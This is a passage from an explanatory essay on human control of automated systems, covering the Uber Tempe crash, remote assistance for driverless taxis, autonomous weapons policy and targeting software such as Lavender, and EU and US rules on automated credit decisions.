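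The operator had driven the route in self-driving mode 73 times, and the NTSB considers her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber made such distraction more likely by cutting the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked recordings from the camera facing the operator.

### What the lost second was worth

After the hold, Uber's software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

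Based on the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and limited its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. The brakes would therefore have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach Uber's deceleration limit, longer than the time left. Police estimated that the car itself could slow at about 9 metres per second squared on that road.

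| Response at 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 35 mph |
| Full braking, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take effect | 15 mph |

Removing the hold would therefore have helped little unless Uber had also relaxed its limits on braking. Those limits made the ride smoother and reduced the harm from false alarms, but they kept the software from braking fully in an emergency. Uber could accept the limits only by assuming the operator would step in.

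The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was careless, but Uber had designed a system in which one person's lapse could be fatal.

### Brakes that do not ask

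The car in Tempe was a Volvo that came with automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Uber's system switched this feature off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's.

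Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 simulations the car slowed enough for her to move out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was testing its own product, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, the system, a driver-assistance feature already in the car, would probably have reduced the harm. After the crash, Uber made it available during self-driving tests and changed its own software to brake even when it could not avoid a collision.

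Like the F-16's ground-collision system, automatic emergency braking acts without permission because there is no time to ask, and it usually does little harm when it is wrong. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, found that cars with versions that detect pedestrians had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but found no reduction on unlit roads at night. Since July 2026, the European Union has required pedestrian and cyclist detection in all new cars.

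### Ten seconds to take over

Regulation 157 uses the driver as a backup in a different way. When the system approaches a situation it can't handle, such as the end of the motorway, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the system normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping the car. It can begin sooner after a serious failure.

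Many drivers can take the wheel within ten seconds, but some need longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading. Drivers who have taken the wheel may not yet drive well. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

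Both studies used simulators, where a slow response has no consequences, so drivers on the road might react differently. But for a safety rule, the range of response times matters more than the average, because a handover period that suits the typical driver still leaves the car without a driver when someone has fallen asleep. Regulation 157 deals with this by requiring a safe fallback, although a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it.

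Handing control to the driver helps only with problems that the system can predict, such as changes in the road ahead. During a ten-second handover, a car going 130 kilometres an hour travels about 360 metres. In Tempe, Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, too late for a handover of that length even if it had recognised her at once. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent.

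### Help from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so companies employ remote assistance agents. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how these agents work. The replies describe several arrangements.

When Waymo's software is uncertain, for example about how to pass an obstacle, it sends a request to whichever qualified human agent is free, as agents do not watch particular cars. The software can reject the agent's advice, and the car drives itself throughout. May Mobility's arrangement is closer to the human approval described earlier, because its agents can authorise a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's agents can drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

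Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet has grown since February, as the later recall of about 4,000 vehicles shows. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the US, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. A round trip to an agent abroad therefore takes half a second, in which a car at 65 mph travels about 15 metres.

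The agent also needs time to look at the scene and answer. Waymo's reply to Markey puts the average for the whole exchange at "a matter of seconds". That would have been too slow in Tempe, where the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Waymo accepts this limit and says remote assistance is not designed to help its cars avoid collisions.

Remote assistance gives a person enough time to respond only if the car can stay safe while it waits. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says that Aurora makes this a safety requirement for its driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck must carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

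### The San Francisco blackout

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. The company eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

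Waymo does not publish how often its cars request help, so any estimate of the staff it needed has to use assumed rates. Suppose each of 3,000 cars normally sends one request an hour and an agent takes one minute to answer. By the staffing test, Waymo needs more than 3,000 × 1/60 = 50 agents, so a team of 70 has some spare capacity.

If the 7,000 crossings took place over five hours and each led to one request, they would add 1,400 requests an hour, for a total of 4,400. The 70 agents can answer only 4,200 an hour, so the backlog would grow by 200 an hour. After five hours, 1,000 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 14 minutes.

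| | Ordinary hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour (assumed) | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| Agents needed | 50 | 73 |
| Agents on duty (February 2026 figure) | 70 | 70 |
| Growth in backlog per hour | None | 200 |

If just one crossing in five had led to a request, 55 agents would have been enough. A backlog still formed, perhaps because the cars made more requests than that, the requests came in bursts, or the agents had less spare time than this example assumes.

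Whatever the real rates were, a company can't plan for a blackout using the number of requests on an average day. Cars usually have trouble with obstacles independently of one another, so ordinary requests are spread out. A power cut affects hundreds of cars at once, just when stopped cars do the most harm. A larger fleet needs more agents for ordinary work and also faces a larger surge in a blackout.

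Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, it replaced many individual approvals with a standing permission. That is reasonable for this task because the rule for a four-way stop is clear and the cars had already crossed thousands of dark junctions. More agents would also have helped, but they would have had little to do on most days.

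California has since added emergency rules that require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other first responders within 30 seconds and let local officials keep driverless cars out of an area, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The 30-second deadline does not apply to requests from the cars themselves.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote agents can also give a quick answer that is wrong. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that was picking up children with its stop sign extended. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation that found the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent.

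Every company that replied to Markey said that its software would ignore dangerous advice. In Waymo's example, an agent proposed a path, but the car waited because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. An agent's answer about what a sign or signal means is harder to check. If the software requested help because it could not interpret the sign or signal, it has no better information with which to overrule the agent.

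The school-bus case shows that the companies' assurance was too broad, though not that the software follows all bad advice. Waymo could protect against this kind of mistake by treating the agent's two possible answers differently. If the agent says that a bus is loading children, the car should wait. If the agent says that it isn't, but the car's cameras suggest otherwise, the car could still wait or request a second opinion. Some cars would wait unnecessarily behind parked buses, but a delay of a minute or two is worth accepting to protect children who may be crossing the road.

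### Markey's criticisms

Markey also objects that Waymo employs agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote assistance staff. They need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in local US road rules, retrains all agents every six months, and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the US. An American licence would be some evidence that an agent knows the rules, but a test on the situations agents face, including school buses, would be better. Markey's office does not say where the agent in the Austin case worked or which licence they held.

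The longer delay to the Philippines seems less important. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents do not drive the cars. An extra tenth of a second each way matters little when an answer takes several seconds. Markey has a stronger point about the lack of a common standard. Companies reported typical one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. No federal rule sets a maximum delay or specifies what a car must do when the delay exceeds it.

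His strongest criticism is that all seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests would reveal little about how well its cars drive, because the software resolves the "vast majority" before an agent answers. That may be true, but Waymo could support the claim by publishing the share of requests that agents answer and the share of answers that change what a car does.

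Regulators need those figures even if competitors should not see them. Regulators also need to know how long the slowest answers take, how often agents are wrong, and how many requests arrive during a blackout or a flood. Without this, a regulator can approve where, how fast and in what weather a car may drive, but can't tell whether enough people will be available when the car needs help.

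## What must a person decide before a weapon fires?

Unlike a self-driving car, a weapon is designed to do harm, so the people who use it must make sure it hits the right target, at a time when the attack is lawful and still makes military sense. This takes several decisions, and a machine can make some of them.

### Five decisions

Before and during an attack, a person or a machine has to decide:

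- whether to use force at all;
- what kind of target to attack, such as tanks or radars;
- which particular target to attack;
- when to fire;
- whether to call off the attack.

Four existing weapons divide these decisions differently. An operator flies an armed drone remotely and watches its video. A homing missile steers itself to a target its crew has chosen. A ship's close-in gun, such as the Phalanx on US warships, uses radar to find and shoot at incoming missiles. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Some loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, but the one in the table, like Israel's Harpy, searches for enemy radars by itself.

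| Decision | Remotely flown drone | Homing missile | Close-in gun in automatic mode | Radar-seeking loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use force at all | Person | Person | Person, by switching the mode on | Person, by launching it |
| Kind of target | Person | Person | Person, in advance | Person, in advance |
| This target | Person | Person | Gun | Munition |
| Fire | Person | Person | Gun | Munition |
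| Call off | Person, sometimes even after launch | Usually nobody, after launch | Person, if there is time | Person, if the design allows it |

The gun is much easier to trust than the loitering munition, although the two look alike in the table, because few things other than a missile fly very fast and straight at a warship. A munition that searches a large area for hours may find a radar beside a hospital, or one that the enemy has abandoned.

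In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) say the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the person who activates one does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, because something in the surroundings triggers the attack. Their report was a joint project of SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

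### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The same munition could therefore be semi-autonomous when an operator sends it after a particular formation of enemy tanks, which counts as a specific group, and autonomous when it may attack any tank of a certain model, which does not.

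The directive treats homing missiles as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make the chosen target likely to be the only one in view when the missile starts searching. That assumption is reasonable for a lone warship in the open sea, but less so in a busy strait. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous mistakes when forces use the weapons.

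The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by studying an area, choosing a type of target and launching a munition that finds and attacks a target of that type on its own. When the Pentagon issued the current text, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted an official as saying that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

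Instead, the directive makes senior officials approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into use. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct each review. Before development, they check several things about the design:

- Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment.
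- The weapon will finish its attack within the time and area they intend, or else stop or ask for further input.
- The design and the plan for using it take account of risks to people and things that are not targets.
- The developers have plans for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to interfere.

Before the weapon enters service, the developers must demonstrate that it works and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. They also need a legal review at both stages. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

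The officials must find the probability of unintended attacks acceptable, but the directive does not require them to reduce risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent, and pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

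These details come from the directive's 2023 text and may have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review a legal requirement, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

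### Attacks too fast for a person

Some of the most automated weapons do not need the senior review. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft against attacks that arrive too quickly or in too great a number. It also exempts those that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft. In both cases, the system may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets, not people.

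The exemption follows from the time test described earlier. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. If the gun had to wait for an officer to understand the screen and press a button, the missile would often hit the ship.

An operator must still be able to stop the system before it causes "unacceptable levels of damage". But the operator has no more time to veto a mistaken shot than to approve a correct one. Supervision mainly helps the operator notice a problem over minutes or hours, such as the gun repeatedly tracking a friendly helicopter, and switch to another mode. The exemption covers only equipment, but that includes aircraft with people inside.

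### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot uses radar to detect aircraft and missiles, classifies them and displays the results to its operators. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

According to the inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working. The operators believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

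A minute was long enough to make a telephone call or look at another unit's radar, but the operators could do neither easily because much of their communications equipment had not yet arrived. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised recognising general types of threat more than false alarms. They had almost no information beyond the display, so their power to veto its classification was of little use.

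Long before the battery reached Kuwait, engineers had made another mistake by defining an anti-radiation missile broadly enough to cover many models from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have used narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Of the five decisions, this was the choice of what kind of target to fire at, and the Tornado's crew died partly because the engineers made it too broad.

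Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005 and found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

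With these numbers, even a very accurate system would be misleading. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms during the war alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would be friendly aircraft. The actual problem was worse, because several batteries might track the same flight. An operator who knew this would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, but one who had practised mostly against real attacks would not.

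The board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. More involvement makes sense when a threat is a minute away. When only a few seconds remain, safety depends more on how narrowly people have defined the target and whether they have kept friendly aircraft out of the area.

### When software proposes the targets

Armed forces also use software to suggest whom or what to attack, and a person approves or rejects each suggestion. Usually no missile is incoming, but time is still short because the software can produce suggestions faster than people can check them.

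The best-known case is Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, into a system called Lavender. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and described himself as "a stamp of approval". The officers said a check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases.

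The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Logs of how long each check took and how often analysts rejected a name could show which account is closer to the truth, but the military has not published them.

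At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, 100 analysts would need about 23 eight-hour days. A commander who wants the whole list approved within days in effect decides how carefully analysts will check it. If 10% of the names were wrong, the system marked about 3,700 people it should not have. Checking that a target is male would catch few of these errors, since a man who is not a militant can share a militant's name or phone.

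Approval becomes a formality when the reviewer would give the same answer whether the target was right or wrong. A quick check may suggest this, but it is not proof, because an analyst who already knows a target well may need little time. A better test is whether analysts have information from outside the software and can reject doubtful targets without trouble from their superiors. An army could also plant errors to test its analysts, as a company can with its approvers. Testing late in a shift as well as early would help detect approval fatigue.

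Under US Directive 3000.09, a weapon that finds and ranks targets is semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review, as long as an operator makes the selection. The directive sets no minimum for what the operator must know or how long the decision must take, so a 20-second approval could be enough to exempt a weapon from review. Software that only compiles a list of targets might not count as a weapon system at all. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain, from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would close this gap in US policy, because reviewers would then have to examine the approval step too.

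### What makes human control meaningful?

Many governments and campaigners want a standard of "meaningful human control" to exclude this kind of formality. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. In their account, the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the weapon, the place where they will use it and the result they want. People must be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the outcome.

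The Patriot crew lacked accurate information about the aircraft and about the likelihood of a false alarm. The officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target had access to more information, but said he did not have time to use it.

In a 2019 paper, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini give the human controller three roles: to prevent a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, to be answerable if the law is broken, and to ensure that a person rather than a machine makes the moral choice to take a life. A reviewer who merely confirms a machine's choice performs none of these roles well, and may be blamed for a decision the machine made. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the target by default, though a machine could prepare the list of options. States could agree on exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles.

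Boulanin and colleagues concentrate on what people can settle before an attack. They group the possible measures into three types:

1. Limits on the weapon restrict its type of target, its task, its area and its operating time. They also include ways to switch it off.
2. Control of the surroundings means using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates.
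3. Supervision lets a person watch the weapon and intervene.

Limits on a weapon's search area and search time are powerful because their effects multiply. Suppose civilian objects that the weapon might mistake for targets appear at a steady rate in each square kilometre. A munition that searches 1,000 square kilometres for six hours will encounter 3,600 times as many of them as one that searches 10 square kilometres for ten minutes. The commander of the smaller search can also check recent images of the whole area before launch, which no one could do thoroughly for the larger one.

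These limits are set in advance, like those for payments and share trades, but the surroundings can change after launch. For example, a family may drive into an area that was empty ten minutes earlier. Boulanin and colleagues therefore combine the three types of measure so that the user can be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and limit them as the law requires. They add that ethical concerns may demand tighter limits on weapons that target people. Directive 3000.09 also restricts a weapon to a time and an area, but leaves both to the commander's intentions. An international rule could set maximums, but a limit suited to the open sea would be far too loose for a city.

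Governments have not agreed on which standard to use. Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website. Australia was not among them. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and British military guidance to "appropriate human oversight". "Meaningful" sets the clearest minimum of these terms because it implies that some kinds of human involvement do not count, whereas "appropriate" could in some circumstances require very little involvement.

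### The case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to want weapons that can fire without waiting for human approval. Ships and bases may face more missiles and drones at once than people can assess. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, which makes the drone useless unless it can choose a target alone. If one side needs a minute to approve each shot and the other doesn't, the slower side may lose its weapons before it can fire them. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, notes that competitors' weapons put pressure on US policy.

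The White House also argues that AI can protect US troops and make attacks more precise, with less harm to civilians. In its June memorandum, it blames earlier governments for slowing adoption through "undue bureaucracy" while rivals deployed autonomous technology with little concern for human oversight.

The argument is strongest for defence against missiles and for the last moments of an attack on a target a person has already chosen. It is much weaker for a list of people to attack over the coming weeks. Hurrying through such a list produces more attacks, but a suspected militant asleep at home doesn't become a threat in the 20 seconds an analyst saves. More precise weapons don't help if the list names the wrong person.

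Speed can also endanger the side that uses it. In a letter to the Pentagon, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops. He warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an accident in a system the military had put into use too quickly. An accident on an ally's territory might lead that ally to withdraw US access to its bases or airspace. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was enough to analyse these risks. The Patriot cases support his concern, since that system had been in service for about two decades when it shot down the Tornado.

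### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the US. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

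Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is limited to present technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading models are too unreliable to power them. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has put Claude or any other leading model in such a weapon.

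The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. National-security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. Anthropic can still decline to sell, but under these terms it cannot supply a model for military missions and keep the power to switch it off.

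The government has a strong argument about weapons already in use. A commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier will disable a system during a battle, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. But Amodei's claim is about reliability, and his company knows more than most about how its models fail. Tests should settle that question, and the senior review already requires them. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request is therefore worrying, because Liang reports that it would cut funding for the department's independent testing office by two thirds. The Senate committee wants that office to confirm that autonomous weapons work as expected.

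### What states decided in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, where a majority hoped to begin negotiating a binding treaty.

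They did not succeed. The conference instead gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, but most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

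Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that on the final night supporters first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone.

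The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, thinks supporters of such rules will now have to work outside the convention. That seems right if they want a treaty soon, since either Russia or the United States can block one again in 2028. Other governments took this route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither ban. They would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too, but it could at least define which kinds of human control count.

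### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closer to agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements with no means of verification, and Russia joined neither. The Senate committee's draft bill would go further by making it illegal under US law to use AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

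The three allies' statement is the broadest, because it also covers the information that leaders receive. The Senate draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A president who has only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles is in much the same position as the Patriot crew. If software produced the warning and no independent source can confirm it, the president still makes the final decision but may have little basis for doubting the warning. During the false alarm of 1980, people could compare the warning with other systems, which mattered at least as much as who was authorised to launch.

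### Why cars and weapons get different rules

In the United States, defence policy commits the military to preserving human judgment, while transport policy increasingly allows companies to remove the driver. One reason is that people fear losing control over life-and-death decisions in war, but see the human driver as a common cause of accidents. Everyone on the road also wants nobody to get hurt, so a regulator can compare a self-driving car with human drivers by counting crashes. No similar count can show whether an attack was lawful, because that depends on what the commander knew, what the attack was meant to achieve and how much harm to civilians it risked.

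The difference is smaller in practice than in the policies. A person can control a machine directly, by steering it or approving its actions, or indirectly, through its design, testing and limits. California controls driverless taxis mostly indirectly, with remote agents to help when a car cannot determine how to proceed. Directive 3000.09 also relies heavily on indirect control, since it allows a weapon to select its own targets once senior officials have approved the design and a commander has chosen where to use it.

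Indirect control works only if someone can find out when it has failed. When Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones, people could see them, and the regulator restricted the cars within days. But witnesses to a mistaken attack may be dead or on the other side of a front line, and the military that made the mistake usually holds the records. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI systems. This would give the officials who approve these weapons some of the evidence that a transport regulator has.

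## When must a person decide on a loan?

A loan application can usually wait a day or two, so a lender has time to let a person decide. But many lenders use software that decides in seconds, and lawmakers have had to settle which of those decisions must involve a person.

Suppose Nadia applies online for a €6,000 loan to buy a used car. The lender collects data about her, turns it into a score, and approves or refuses the loan. If it refuses, she may want to challenge the decision. The law applies a different control at each stage.

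| Stage | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as health or religion, or information from social networks | Lenders may not discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other traits |
| Score | A score counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it | No general equivalent |
| Decision | Software may decide alone only under one of three exceptions | Software may decide alone |
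| Appeal | The applicant can obtain an explanation and ask for a review by a person | The lender must give its main reasons but need not offer a review |

### What the lender may know

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 except mortgages. Lenders must assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the information must also be proportionate to the loan, so a lender should ask for less information about someone who wants to borrow €200 than about someone who wants €50,000.

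The directive bars the assessment from using any information from social networks or the "special categories" of data in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, but another article of the directive forbids discrimination on these and other grounds, unless objective criteria justify different terms.

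The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. But a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as age doesn't count against older applicants. The Act does not ban social-network data as such.

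### Why removing a trait does not remove its effect

A lender that never sees an applicant's ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups very differently, because other data may act as a proxy for it. Suppose 1,000 people, half from group A and half from group B, apply for loans in a town with two districts.

| | Group A | Group B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North district | 400 | 100 | 95% |
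| South district | 100 | 400 | 90% |

The lender's model is not given anyone's group, but it refuses everyone who lives in the south because defaults are more common there. As a result, it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Of the 500 people it refuses, 450 would have repaid. If repayment doesn't vary by group within the south, 360 of those 450 belong to group B.

German law forbids lenders from using a score calculated only from address data. The lender in this example could comply by adding one more piece of information, even if it hardly changed the score. Removing the address might not help much either, since the model could pick up the same pattern from where people shop or work.

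Comparing approval rates and repayment between groups is a more reliable check, but the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to. US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex for this purpose. For other consumer loans, the rules generally prevent lenders from asking about race, so they can only estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. Discrimination is harder to find when the people who audit a model don't have these traits, even though it makes sense to withhold them from the model itself.

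US regulators have also disagreed about whether unintended effects count as discrimination. For decades they treated a neutral rule that harmed one group much more than others as possible discrimination, unless the lender had a good business reason for it. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the detailed rules under the Act, set out to remove this test. Without it, a lender could defend the model in the example by showing that nobody had chosen the address to exclude group B.

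### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's explanatory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Regulators have also enforced the article outside lending. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to an €825 million fine against Uber.

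A lender may still let software decide, but only if an automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it and protects the applicant, or the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 22 can apply to credit agencies that only supply scores. For years, agencies could argue that it did not, because the banks made the decisions. OQ, a German woman, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and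 their weights secret.

The Court found that the case met all three conditions of Article 22. The word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA had produced the score automatically. The score significantly affected OQ because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, and the agency needs one of the three exceptions.

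The Court's main practical reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ. The bank would have to explain it but generally couldn't, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment also makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. But it does not define "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The facts might differ at another bank. If employees there approved only 10 of every 1,000 applicants with poor scores, the score would plainly be determining the outcome. If they approved 300, the bank could argue that its employees were making the decisions. A regulator could check by asking for these numbers, although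 a bank could make its employees look more independent of the score by encouraging them to overrule it more often, without their decisions getting any better.

### What counts as an explanation

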